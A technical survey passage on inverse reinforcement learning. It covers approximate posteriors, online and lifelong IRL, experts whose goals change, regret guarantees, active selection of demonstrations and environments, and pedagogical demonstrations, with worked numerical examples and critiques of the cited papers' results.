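An approximate posterior can also be too narrow even when the prior is reasonable. The width of AVRIL's posterior depends heavily on its weight λ. Bajgar and colleagues tested AVRIL on a three-by-three grid where most posterior standard deviations should have been between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.1, the posterior was essentially the prior. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviations were below 0.2 in five of the nine squares, and with λ = 0.5 they were below 0.001 in eight. AVRIL's designers gave no rule for choosing λ, and a user without the true posterior has no obvious way to tell which setting is right.

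Bajgar and colleagues say that QVIRL has no such parameter, but this is true only in small environments. In continuous ones, QVIRL needs a weight to balance the prior against the demonstrations, though they report that the method is robust to this weight. QVIRL also depends on β, which is discussed in a later section. Its Gaussian form can't represent a skewed or two-peaked posterior, although they found that posteriors in a small grid stayed roughly Gaussian when the prior was Gaussian.

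In practice, researchers can check an approximation against MCMC only in small environments, where MCMC is feasible. In the Atari games, they can instead check how much probability a method gives to expert actions it hasn't seen. QVIRL's average log-probability was −2.09 in Pong and −5.19 in Space Invaders, well above IQ-Learn's −12.43 and −8.99. But both games have six actions in their standard versions, so a uniform guess would score −1.79. If the reported figures are averages per action, as seems likely, QVIRL was confidently wrong often enough to do worse than a uniform guess.

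## Revising one reward estimate as each trajectory arrives

In the fork example from the previous section, the learner could discard each observation after updating its probabilities. That requires an exact posterior, which is rarely practical. Online IRL instead keeps a single estimate of the reward and corrects it when new data arrive.

*Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (Li and Burdick, 2017) gives the example of monitoring a person's movements over the long term. An ordinary method would have to store every past observation and refit the reward to all of them whenever someone needed an updated estimate, which is slow because refitting requires so much planning. Some users also need an estimate before the expert has finished. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) describes rescuers who must work out where a gunman is heading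 while the gunman is still moving.

### The update at a fork

Maximum-entropy IRL improves a linear reward by comparing the expert's feature counts with the counts that the current reward predicts. An online learner makes the same comparison for one trajectory τ at a time:

w ← w + η [f(τ) − Σ p(τ′) f(τ′)],

where η is the step size.

Suppose the only feature is "went left", with weight θ, so the learner predicts left with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). It starts at θ = 0 with a constant step of 1, and the expert goes left, left, right. The learner first predicts left with probability 0.5. The expert goes left, so θ rises by the difference between 1 and 0.5, to 0.5. The predicted probability is now 0.62, and the second left raises θ by 0.38 to 0.88. The learner then predicts left with probability 0.71, but the expert goes right, so θ falls to 0.17. A batch fit to all three turns gives θ = 0.69,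 at which the predicted probability of left is 2/3.

| Order of the three turns | Constant step of 1 | Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 | Batch fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left, right | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Left, right, left | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Right, left, left | 0.59 | −0.01 | 0.69 |

With a constant step size η, the latest turn influences the estimate most. Near θ = 0 the curvature of the loss is 0.25, so each update multiplies the influence of all earlier turns by 1 − 0.25η. After ten more turns, a turn keeps about 6% of its influence with a step size of 1, and 78% with a step size of 0.1. The estimate also never converges. If the expert is indifferent and the step size is 0.1, θ keeps fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

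Steps of 1/t let the estimate settle, but in this example they give the earliest turn too much weight. They would weight all the data equally if the curvature were 1. Here it is at most 0.25, so equal weighting needs steps of roughly 4/t once the estimate is close. A step size that suits one problem can therefore be badly wrong for another, and with three observations the choice affects the estimate as much as the data do.

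### Updating after every action

Li and Burdick revise the reward after each action, using the Boltzmann model. The gradient of the log-probability of action a in state s is

β [∇Q(s, a) − Σ P(a′ | s) ∇Q(s, a′)],

so the learner has to know how each Q-value responds to the reward's parameters. This is awkward because a Q-value depends on the maximum over the next state's actions, and the maximum has a kink wherever the best action changes. One of their two solutions replaces the maximum with (1/k) log Σ exp(kQ), which is smooth. For two actions with equal Q-values, this is too high by 0.69 when k = 1 and by 0.007 when k = 100.

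The smoothed Q-values have gradients that obey a recursion of their own,

∇Q(s, a) = E[∇r(s′) + γ ∇V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the smoothed maximum in the next state, and ∇V(s′) is a weighted average of the gradients of the actions there. The program sweeps through the states until these numbers stop changing, much as ordinary planning does for the Q-values themselves. Li and Burdick call this Bellman gradient iteration. The storage and the work per update don't grow with the length of the history, although every update still requires planning.

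They tested it on ten-by-ten grids with 150,000 observed actions, and the correlation between the learned and the true reward rose as observations accumulated. Because the method finds only local optima, they ran 30 copies from random starting points and at each moment used the one with the highest likelihood. The learner stores only the latest observation, so this choice seems to rest on a single action. The step size for the linear reward was 0.00001, so a handful of demonstrations would hardly have moved the estimate. In a simulated home, a cleaning robot observed 5,000 of a person's movements to learn which areas needed the most attention. With a neural-network reward, it used less energy than a robot that cleaned uniformly.

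Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm set its own step size. For each new piece of expert data, their learner draws one sample from its own policy and updates

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − Pᵢ [∇c(expert) − ∇c(learner)],

where c is a cost, the negative of a reward. The matrix Pᵢ acts as the step size and follows its own recursion,

Pᵢ = [(Pᵢ₋₁ + M)⁻¹ + ∇²c(expert) − ∇²c(learner)]⁻¹.

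The idea comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. Suppose there is one parameter and the second-derivative terms always add up to 0.25. Without M, the step shrinks towards 4/t, the size that gives observations equal weight at the fork. With M = 0.0001, the value Ghanem and colleagues used, the step stops shrinking at about 0.02. This gives the learner an effective memory of about 200 observations, so it stays responsive to new data.

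The recursion would not behave like this at the actual fork, however. The curvature there comes entirely from log Z, which Ghanem and colleagues replace with an upper bound that is linear in the cost so that they can update the loss one piece at a time. For a reward that is linear in its parameters, both second derivatives are zero, so the step grows by M with every observation. For a neural network, they are generally not zero, but their difference can have either sign.

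The method still learned quickly in simulation. Each learner had a single expert run, which it saw again in every training episode. Scores were averaged over all episodes and scaled so that the expert scored 1, so they depend on how fast a method learned as well as on its final result. In the Mountain Car task, the recursive method scored 0.68 and the best of five alternatives scored 0.25. In the Hopper task, the scores were 0.803 and 0.799, a difference well within the margin of error. The alternatives revised their rewards only at the end of an episode, which accounts for some of the difference in speed. The networks in these control tasks had only two layers of 16 units, and the second-derivative matrix would be much larger for bigger networks because it grows with the square of the number of parameters.

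### Running averages and hidden stretches

A learner can discard its data without forgetting anything. Under the maximum-entropy model with a linear reward, demonstrations affect the fit only through their average feature counts. The learner can store this average and the number of runs behind it, and combine them with each new batch:

new average = (n_old × old average + n_new × average of the new runs) / (n_old + n_new).

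At the fork, the learner would store the fraction of left turns (2/3) and the number of turns (three), and the fit would be 0.69 whatever order the turns came in. The learner still has to refit the weights, but it can start from the previous ones, which are usually close to the new ones.

In *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018) divide learning into sessions. Each session takes the previous reward estimate and the demonstrations that have arrived since the last session, and returns a revised estimate. Earlier methods also fit this description. For example, a method that Rhinehart and Kitani published in 2017 forecasts the goals of a person wearing a camera, and revises its reward weights each time the wearer reaches a goal.

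Arora and colleagues' own method also handles trajectories that the learner sees only in part. It averages the feature counts over every possible completion of the hidden part, weighting each completion by its probability under the current reward estimate. It then refits the reward to the averaged counts and repeats both steps until the reward weights converge.

Suppose the learner in the cup room sees the robot leave the door and arrive at the cup, but nothing in between. It records the number of carpet crossings it already predicted, which is 0.67 if its carpet weight is zero and 0.21 if the weight is −2. A run whose path is hidden between the door and the cup therefore provides no evidence about the carpet.

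However, the running average keeps the figure that was first recorded. If the learner records 0.67 for the hidden run at the start and then sees nine complete runs, two of them across the carpet, its average is 0.27 and the fitted weight is −1.7. A batch learner would recompute the hidden run with each new weight and get −1.9. With hidden data, the incremental method's answer therefore differs slightly from the batch method's and is biased toward the learner's early guesses.

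Arora and colleagues prove two results about convergence. One is that the likelihood of the demonstrations does not fall from one session to the next, provided that the earlier data greatly outnumber the new. The condition excludes the early sessions, where a surprising run could change the estimate most. The other result concerns fully visible data. With probability at least

1 − 2K exp(−nε²(1 − γ)² / 2K²),

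the log-likelihood of the n observed runs under the true weights exceeds their log-likelihood under the learned weights by at most ε, where K is the number of features. This is less informative than it looks. If a session runs until the fit converges, the learned weights are the ones that make the observed runs most likely, so the true weights can't beat them on those runs at all. A bound on future runs, or on the weights themselves, would be more useful.

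In the experiments, a simulated robot watched two guards patrol a hallway and then had to reach a target without entering their view. It inferred each guard's reward from six features and used these estimates to predict the patrol. The incremental method ended up about as accurate as the batch method, in as little as a quarter of the time. With the guards in full view, the robot reached the target unseen in about 65% of runs using the incremental method, while its success rate with the batch method never exceeded 40%.

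Arora and colleagues point to timeouts, runs in which the learner failed to produce an estimate in time. More than half of the batch method's runs timed out when most of the patrol was hidden, but only 10% did when all of it was visible. Timeouts can therefore explain at most ten points of the 25-point gap in the fully visible case, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that other factors played a role.

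### Learning before the run is over

A session still needs at least one finished run. Liu and Zhu update after each step of a run in progress. They set this up as two nested problems. The inner problem finds the policy π_θ that is best for the current reward r_θ, with a bonus for randomness. The outer problem adjusts θ to reduce the loss at each step t,

L_t(θ) = −γᵗ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) + (λγᵗ/2) ‖θ − θ̄‖²,

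where θ̄ is a set of parameters learned beforehand from related tasks. Solving the inner problem completely at each step would take too long, so their algorithm, MERIT-IRL, improves the policy once and the reward once before the next observation arrives.

A learner can update the reward by comparing the expert's steps so far with the same number of its own, but this treats the latest step as the end of the run. Suppose the expert turns left at a junction into a long corridor that leads only to the cup, while the right-hand corridor leads only to the charger. Until the expert reaches the cup, this comparison can raise the reward of the left corridor but not of the cup.

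MERIT-IRL instead uses the learner's policy to complete the expert's run from its latest step, then compares the result with a full run of that policy from the start. The completed run ends at the cup. If the learner's policy is equally likely to take either corridor, half of its full runs end there. The gradient for "at the cup" is the difference, 0.5 if we ignore discounting, so the learner can raise the cup's reward several steps before the expert gets there.

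Like the learned priors described earlier, the penalty on the distance from θ̄ keeps the reward from overfitting the first few steps. Each step adds γᵗ to the weight of the data and λγᵗ to the weight of the penalty, so the penalty stays equally strong relative to the data, whereas a Bayesian prior matters less as evidence accumulates.

Liu and Zhu tested the method on simulated robots that had to hold a target speed, and on simulated investors trading 30 real stocks over 252 days of 2021. The investors differed in how much risk they would accept. The table gives the total reward earned after the learner had seen one whole run, averaged over ten test tasks.

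| Method | HalfCheetah robot | Stock market |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the run, with the penalty (MERIT-IRL) | −215 | 387 |
| Completes the run, without the penalty | −387 | 257 |
| Compares only the steps so far, with the penalty | −548 | 192 |
| Compares only the steps so far, without the penalty | −765 | 72 |
| Has the complete run from the start, with the penalty | −209 | 390 |
| Expert | −182 | 403 |

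Completing the run helped more than the penalty did, and the two together nearly matched a learner that had the whole run from the start. MERIT-IRL performed about as well as the robot expert after 400 of 1,000 steps, while the version without the penalty needed more than 900. In the stock market, it took 140 days to reach a similar level. In a simulation of the gunman, its policy always reached the gunman's goal after 80 of 140 steps. However, the related tasks were very close to the test tasks. The robots' test speeds were between 1.5 and 2.0, and the 50 related tasks covered speeds from 0 to 3.

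### Revising only after a mistake

If an owner watches a household robot do an errand and is satisfied, the robot may not need another demonstration. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a learner that faces a series of tasks and receives a demonstration only when its policy falls short of the best one by more than ε. Each task has its own known reward, such as for parking the car, and the owner adds a hidden reward that stays the same across tasks, such as for courtesy to pedestrians.

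With one unknown weight, the method amounts to repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Suppose the robot knows that the carpet weight lies between −1 and 0, and guesses −0.5. In the next task, crossing the carpet saves time worth 0.6, so the robot crosses. If the owner objects, the weight must be below −0.5, and the next guess is −0.75. If the owner is satisfied, the robot changes nothing.

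With d unknown weights, the robot keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true weights and acts on its centre. After a mistake, the owner's demonstration is better than the robot's policy under the true weights but no better under the centre. This rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the robot draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half. Each cut reduces the volume by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))). No cut can remove the weights very close to the true ones, so the volume can't shrink forever, and the total number of mistakes is at most

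2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε).

For ε = 0.1, this is 48 mistakes with two weights and about 1,065 with ten. Amin and colleagues also prove that some series of tasks forces any learner to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes, so the best possible dependence on d lies between d and d².

The bound holds for any series of tasks, including one that an adversary picks. It guarantees something about behaviour under the true reward in tasks the robot has not seen before, which most theorems about IRL don't. But it doesn't determine when the mistakes will happen. If every errand in the first year is alike, the robot may make one mistake, learn almost nothing else about the owner, and make the next mistake in the second year. Amin and colleagues show that once no possible task could cause another mistake, the centre lies within ε of the true weights, but a robot that can't choose its tasks can't bring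 this about.

The basic version assumes that the owner reveals the optimal policy's average behaviour. A single run is a noisy sample of that behaviour, so a second version collects a batch of mistakes before each cut, and its bound grows roughly as d²/ε². The owner starts each demonstration from the state where the robot went wrong, because a fresh run from the beginning might never reach it. Both versions rely on the owner to notice every serious mistake and demonstrate the right behaviour. After one bad demonstration, the ellipsoid may exclude the true weights, and the algorithm has no way to restore them.

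### When a new task changes an old estimate

Amin and colleagues' learner tries to find one hidden reward. In *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2022) consider tasks whose rewards differ but have parts in common. Their example is a robot that learns to load a dishwasher and later to set a table. Both tasks involve dishes, so what the robot learns from setting the table might also correct its reward estimate for loading the dishwasher.

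Their method, ELIRL, writes the reward weights of task t as

θ⁽ᵗ⁾ = L s⁽ᵗ⁾.

The columns of L are reward components that all tasks share, and s⁽ᵗ⁾ says how much of each component task t uses. For a new task, the learner first runs ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, which gives a stand-alone estimate α and a matrix H of the curvature around it. It then chooses the s that minimises

(α − Ls)ᵀ H (α − Ls) + μ‖s‖₁.

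H penalises errors more heavily in the directions that the demonstrations determined well. The last term favours using few components. Finally, the learner revises L to suit all the tasks so far. This requires only a summary of the old tasks, and the work per task does not grow with the number of tasks.

Suppose one component is a penalty for dropping things. After the dishwasher task, its value is −2 and its coefficient for that task is 1. Demonstrations of table-setting then change the value to −2.5, so the dishwasher penalty also becomes −2.5 without any new dishwasher demonstrations. This may be an improvement, since the first estimate came from few runs. If it isn't, the learner can recompute the dishwasher coefficient from the α and H it stored. If the dishwasher runs had strongly supported a penalty of −2, the coefficient would fall to about 0.8, which would return the penalty to about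 −2.

Mendez and colleagues tested ELIRL on 100 tasks in a gridworld with coloured objects and on 100 simulated drivers. Once it had trained on enough tasks, it learned more accurate rewards than single-task maximum-entropy IRL. Rewards for earlier tasks also tended to improve as L changed. Some of the earliest got worse, but choosing the coefficients again reduced these losses and increased the gains on other tasks. In the gridworld, ELIRL took 17.1 seconds per task, compared with 16.6 for maximum-entropy IRL and 1,008 for a stronger single-task method based on Gaussian processes. ELIRL outperformed the Gaussian-process method when it chose the coefficients again.

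The learner had 32 demonstrations of each gridworld task and 256 of each driver, so this was not few-shot learning. The designers chose the number of components from what they knew about the tasks. The method's practical advantage over the meta-learned priors described earlier is that the tasks can arrive one at a time.

### Experts who change

Everything so far assumes that the expert wants the same thing throughout. Suppose the expert at the fork goes left ten times, changes their mind, and goes right ten times. A batch fit gives left a probability of 50%, which doesn't match the expert's behaviour before or after the change. A learner with steps of 1/t still gives left 65% after the ten right turns. A learner with a constant step of 1 needs three right turns to start favouring right, and ends with left at 13%. It can follow the change because it forgets older trajectories, which is also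 why it was inaccurate for a steady expert.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) keeps the step size constant so that the estimate can follow a reward that jumps from time to time. Its analysis models the jumps as a Markov chain, in which the next reward depends only on the current one, but the algorithm has no access to this model. A larger step follows jumps faster but makes the estimate noisier between them, so no constant step suits every expert.

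Another option is to cut the data into segments and fit each one afresh. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) does this for a game of Snake in which the expert's reward keeps changing. Fitting took about 9 milliseconds per segment and 432 milliseconds for the whole game. Refitting is therefore fast enough, but each segment contains little data. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this shortage with priors about how rewards change, for example that they switch as few times as possible or that rewards at different times share features. If the prior favors few switches, the learner treats one odd turn at the fork as noise but infers a new goal from ten in a row.

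Several of the methods above would adapt poorly if the reward changed. Arora and colleagues' running average gives the oldest run as much weight as the newest. MERIT-IRL discounts later steps, so with γ = 0.99 the 400th step of a run has 2% of the weight of the first. Amin and colleagues' ellipsoid may not contain the owner's new weights. Li and Burdick mention changing preferences as a reason for learning online, and their constant step size should help, but the rewards in their tests stayed fixed.

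Behaviour can also change while the goal stays the same, because the expert is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of films before finding out that they like thrillers. The early choices are poor evidence of what this person likes. Giving old data less weight helps here too, but a learner would be wrong to attribute the early choices to a different goal.

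### What low regret guarantees

Many guarantees for online methods bound regret, the loss a learner accumulates beyond that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. At the fork, the loss for each turn is minus the log of the probability that the learner gave it. Over the turns left, left, right, the learner with a constant step of 1 has a total loss of 2.39. The best fixed weight, 0.69, has a total loss of 1.91, so the regret is 0.48. If regret grows more slowly than the number of observations T, the average regret per observation goes to zero.

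For linear rewards, Liu and Zhu prove that the expected regret of MERIT-IRL grows no faster than log T. For other rewards, the loss may have many local minima, so they bound a weaker quantity, local regret, which is the sum over time of the squared slope of the average loss so far at the learner's current parameters. Local regret grows no faster than √T log T, so on average the learner is close to a point where small changes to the parameters no longer reduce the loss.

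Discounting makes both results weaker than they appear. With γ = 0.99, the weights of all the steps add up to at most 100, however long the run. If there are finitely many actions and rewards are bounded, the loss on each step is bounded, so the total is too. A learner that stayed at θ̄ and never updated would then also satisfy both bounds, up to the constants, so the evidence that the updates help comes from the experiments.

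Even a strong regret bound would not identify the reward, because regret measures only how well the learner predicts. In the three-square corridor, the "cup" and "middle" rewards give identical move probabilities, so a learner that holds the wrong one from the first step has the same loss as a learner that holds the right one, and its regret can be zero. The best fixed choice is also a weak standard of comparison when the expert changes. For the expert who went left ten times and right ten times, the best fixed prediction gives left and right equal probability.

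Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a similar gap when the expert is the one with low regret. In their simplest setting, an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees its reward, while an observer sees only the actions. The observer knows only that the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. It can do well by predicting that the agent's most recent action is the best one. Its total shortfall is then at most 1 plus the agent's regret. If the agent's regret over 10,000 rounds is 100, the observer's shortfall is at most 101, an average of about 0.01 per round.

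The observer cannot recover the rewards under the same assumption. For any method the observer uses, there is some agent for which the accumulated error in the estimated rewards grows in proportion to T. This is because an agent that has learned that left is better can go left from then on, whether left is better by 0.1 or by 0.9.

The observer can do better if the agent keeps making mistakes in a known way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for a Boltzmann-rational agent whose own estimates converge to the true rewards. The observer's average error goes to zero if the observer knows β and the sum of the rewards over all actions. For example, if β = 1 and such an agent goes left rather than right 73% of the time, the reward for going left must be about 1 higher than the reward for going right.

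## Choosing which demonstrations to collect, and when to stop

The learners described so far use whatever demonstrations they are given, but some demonstrations are far more informative than others. In the cup room, a single run with the cup moved is better evidence of the owner's goal than a thousand with the cup in its usual corner. A learner that can get only a few demonstrations should therefore benefit from choosing them. Researchers call this active IRL.

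### Which state to ask about

Lopes, Melo and Montesano introduced active IRL in 2009. Their learner picks one state at a time and asks the expert which action to take there. It chooses the state with the highest value of

H(Π_s | D),

where Π_s is the list of probabilities with which the expert takes each action in state s, and D is the demonstrations so far. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the learner is certain and one bit when two values are equally likely.

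The rule can waste questions on states where the learner already knows what to do. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, A and B. In A, one action earns either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the other earns 1. In B, each of two actions earns 3 with probability 90% and 2 with probability 10%, so the learner doesn't know which is better. The entropy is 1 bit in A and 0.86 bits in B, so the learner asks about A, where no answer could change its policy. With β = 2, the expert takes the better action in A 99.97% of the time if it earns 5 and 99.9994% of the time if it earns 7. The rule treats these nearly equal probabilities as entirely different values, and grouping such probabilities together would avoid this particular mistake.

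Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look at what the robot stands to lose. Their learner asks about the state with the highest value of

VaR_α(V*(s) − V^π(s)),

where π is the robot's current policy, V^π(s) is the total reward it would earn from state s, and V*(s) is the best achievable total. Both totals depend on the unknown reward, so the learner computes the loss for many rewards sampled from the posterior. The value at risk, VaR, is the loss that the policy stays within with probability α. With 100 samples and α = 0.95, it is the 95th smallest loss.

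In one gridworld, every route from the right-hand side crosses a blue square. For the second question, the entropy rule selected a state beside a blue square, although the robot could not avoid blue from there. The risk rule selected a state beside a yellow square, where the answer could change the route. On random eight-by-eight grids with 48 features, the risk rule also reduced the robot's loss faster.

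The risk rule has a weakness too, because it counts losses from later decisions as part of a state's risk. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that passes a minor junction and then a major one. At the minor junction, one action earns 2 and the other loses 2. At the major junction, one earns 10 and the other loses 10. The robot doesn't know which action is better at either junction. With γ = 0.9, the worst loss is 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the minor junction and 20 from the major one, so the rule selects the minor junction for the robot to ask about. If runs start at either junction equally often, a clear answer there lowers the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas a clear answer about the major junction would lower it to 1.

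### Asking for whole runs

Asking about isolated states is awkward in a task such as driving, where an expert makes many small decisions every second. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose a starting state and have the expert complete a run from there. The learner picks the start s₀ with the highest expected information gain,

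EIG(s₀) = E[log p(τ | r, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀, D)].

The average is over rewards r from the posterior and over the runs τ that an expert with reward r would produce. The formula compares how well someone who knew the reward could predict the run with how well the learner can predict it now.

At the fork from earlier, with three equally likely hypotheses and β = 2, the learner gives left a probability of 50%, so it has one bit of uncertainty about the next turn. Someone who knew the true hypothesis would have 0.53 bits of uncertainty if the expert has a preference and one bit if not, or 0.68 bits on average. The expected gain from watching one turn is the difference, 0.32 bits. At another fork, where the learner already knows that the expert is indifferent, it also has one bit of uncertainty about the next turn, but the expected gain from watching is zero.

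A learner that only looks for unpredictable behaviour can end up requesting demonstrations that teach it nothing about the reward. The one earlier method for choosing whole runs, which Kweon, Hwang and Park published in 2023, has this flaw because it adds up the uncertainty about the expert's actions along the run. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with a "jail" square that the expert can never leave. Every action in the jail has the same result, so the expert acts at random there. The method requested demonstrations from the jail every time and learned nothing.

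Computing the information gain takes some work because the learner has to simulate the expert's response from every possible start. Bajgar and colleagues sampled 20 rewards and simulated two runs for each. Concentrating on promising starts gave the same results with about half as many simulations. Choosing demonstrations well also requires a reliable posterior. They tried variational inference in the style of AVRIL, but its uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing queries, so they used slower sampling methods. QVIRL's later results suggest that a better approximation can be reliable enough for this purpose.

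In both test environments, choosing starting states by information gain left less uncertainty about the reward than choosing them at random, and produced better policies. A whole run was more informative than a single action. But runs averaged 8.8 steps, and the same number of separately chosen single actions was more informative than a run, because many steps of a run pass through states where the learner has little left to learn. The better choice depends on whether the expert finds it easier to complete a run, such as a minute of driving, or to label nine separate snapshots.

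### Aiming at a guarantee

Information about the reward is not always useful to the robot. Once the robot knows that lava is bad enough to avoid, it doesn't need to learn exactly how bad. PAC-EIG, which Bajgar and colleagues proposed later in 2025, therefore chooses demonstrations for the information they would give about the robot's own mistakes.

The goal is a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC). Under the learner's posterior, its expected return must be within ε of the best achievable with probability at least 1 − δ. The method works with the immediate regret,

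V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)),

which is the loss from making the policy's move in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If this is below ε(1 − γ) in every state, the discounted losses over a whole run add up to less than ε. For each state and each alternative action, the learner labels the policy's move correct, approximately correct or incorrect, depending on whether its regret relative to that alternative is zero, below ε(1 − γ), or larger. The labels are uncertain because the reward is, and the learner picks the query that should reveal most about them. In Bajgar and colleagues' earlier example it would ask about state B, because it already knows the labels in A.

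The proof that this works has three steps. If no policy meets the PAC condition yet, there must be a state where the robot's move has a probability of at least δ/S of being seriously wrong, where S is the number of states. An expert behaves differently there depending on whether the move is right or wrong, so watching yields at least some minimum amount of information. The learner's initial uncertainty about the labels is finite, so it can't keep gaining that minimum for ever. With A actions, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

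4 log 3 × A³(A − 1)⁴S² / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²).

Bajgar and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with an expert who makes mistakes. The number is too large to be a practical guide. It is about three million for a room with nine squares and two actions, with β = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1.

In practice the method needed far fewer. On a ten-by-ten grid where runs could start from only two squares, a version that weights each state by how often the robot visits it reached zero regret within 50 single-action queries and met the PAC condition with ε = δ = 0.1. The risk rule and a rule that seeks information about the reward both did worse. Plain PAC-EIG, the version in the theorem, did only about as well as those two rules, so the weighting seems to account for the advantage. When runs could start anywhere on an eight-by-eight grid, the risk rule roughly matched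 the new methods.

### Choosing the environment

These rules set where the expert starts in a fixed environment, and no starting square in the cup room would distinguish a reward for the cup from a reward for the corner. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead lets the learner choose the dynamics. The learner has a list of environments that share one unknown reward, and in each round it picks one for the expert to demonstrate the task in. The aim is to learn a reward that leads to good policies in every environment on the list, so the measure of success is the suboptimality in the worst one. This suits cases where changing the environment is easier than demonstrating in it. A robotics lab, for example, can quickly change the weight or friction of an object.

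To compare environments, the method uses the curvature of the loss, which determines how accurately demonstrations fix each reward weight. Let H_k be the total curvature from the first k rounds and H_P the curvature that one more round in environment P would add. The score of P is

g(P) = ‖H_k^(−1/2) H_P H_k^(−1/2)‖,

where the double bars stand for the largest eigenvalue. An environment scores highly if it would reveal a lot about something the learner knows little about. Suppose the learner has spent ten rounds in a room that reveals only the carpet weight and one round in a room that reveals only the value of the cup. One more carpet round would add a tenth to what it knows about carpets, which gives a score of 0.1. One more cup round would double what it knows about the cup, which gives a score of 1, so the learner picks the cup room.

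The curvature depends on the true reward, so early scores can be wrong. The method therefore starts with a warm-up that cycles through the list. Once the estimate is good enough, it always picks the environment with the highest score. After n rounds of m runs each, the suboptimality in every environment on the list is at most of order

d⋆ d_U / (nm),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent directions in the reward weights that the environments can identify between them, and d⋆ is a related number that also grows with the randomness of the environments. Doubling the number of runs roughly halves the error. The length of the list doesn't appear in the formula, although a longer list lengthens the warm-up. The corresponding guarantee for cycling all the way through has the length of the list in place of d_U, because cycling keeps returning to environments that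 have nothing left to reveal.

One test used sets of 100 random seven-by-seven mazes with three goals of different value. Choosing by score with no warm-up took 20 runs to reach the suboptimality that cycling reached in 100. With a warm-up of a third of the budget, the method caught up after about 60 runs. The learner often picked mazes in which walls cut off every goal. In such a maze the simulated expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding. The learner needs to find this out if it starts with a separate unknown reward for every square and action.

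Another test used random environments with 20 states. The table gives the worst suboptimality, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. In the "even" training sets, all ten environments differed from one another about equally. In the "uneven" sets, some were near-duplicates and others were very unusual.

| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by score from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
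| Warm-up, then choosing by score | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Choosing environments matters most when the available set is uneven. With an uneven set, the learner concentrated on five environments whose rewards transferred well to the others, plus the most unusual one. With an even set, it came close to cycling through the environments. When all the environments revealed the same things, every method did about equally well.

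Environment design, a 2024 method by Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, looks for the environment where the current reward estimate is expected to perform worst. It has no comparable guarantee and needs more computation than the score-based method, which reuses policies it has already computed. In round k, environment design solves on the order of k planning problems for each candidate environment, or about 2,000 in round 20 with 100 mazes.

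The theorem explains less of this success than it appears to. It applies only after a warm-up that grows steeply with the length of a run. With the experiments' settings, including runs of 100 steps, the warm-up would take more than ten million rounds, but the experiments lasted only 100 rounds. The theorem also guarantees an advantage over cycling only when the list is longer than d_U. The maze learner had 245 reward weights and 100 mazes, so d_U was probably greater than 100. The evidence for choosing by score therefore comes mainly from the experiments, which were small, with at most 49 states, and used simulated experts that followed the learner's noise model exactly. The method also assumes that the reward is linear in known features. In the mazes, choosing all the environments in advance did worse than cycling, though it would be more convenient for the expert.

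### Demonstrations chosen by the teacher

The expert knows the reward and can choose informative demonstrations without being asked. To teach someone what an even number is, 2, 18 and 202 are better examples than 2, 2 and 2. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher who picks a run τ with probability

P_show(τ | R) ∝ P(R | τ)^α,

where P(R | τ) is the probability that an observer would give to the true reward R after seeing the run. The higher α is, the more strongly the teacher favours the clearest run.

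Suppose the owner in the cup room doesn't mind crossing the carpet, so the true carpet weight is 0, and the observer thinks 0 and −5 are equally likely. Under the maximum-entropy model, an owner who is only doing the errand crosses the carpet in 67% of runs. A run across the carpet raises the observer's probability for the true weight to 98%, and a run round the edge lowers it to 25%. A teacher with α = 1 therefore crosses in 89% of runs, and one with α = 5 almost always does.

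Ho and colleagues tested whether people do this. In their second experiment, 58 people moved across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which cost points. Half just did the task, and the other half knew that a partner would learn the colours by watching them. The second group took routes through more of the safe colours. They also stepped back and forth between safe tiles, revisiting tiles an average of 1.38 times per round, compared with 0.10 for the first group. A standard IRL algorithm that assumed everyone was just doing the task still recovered the true reward more accurately from the second group.

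That last result depends on a restriction by Ho and colleagues, who let the algorithm give a positive reward only to the goal tile. Without this limit, an algorithm that sees someone pacing back and forth on purple tiles could reasonably conclude that the person likes purple. A learner that treats teaching as ordinary behaviour can misread the actions a person adds to help it learn.

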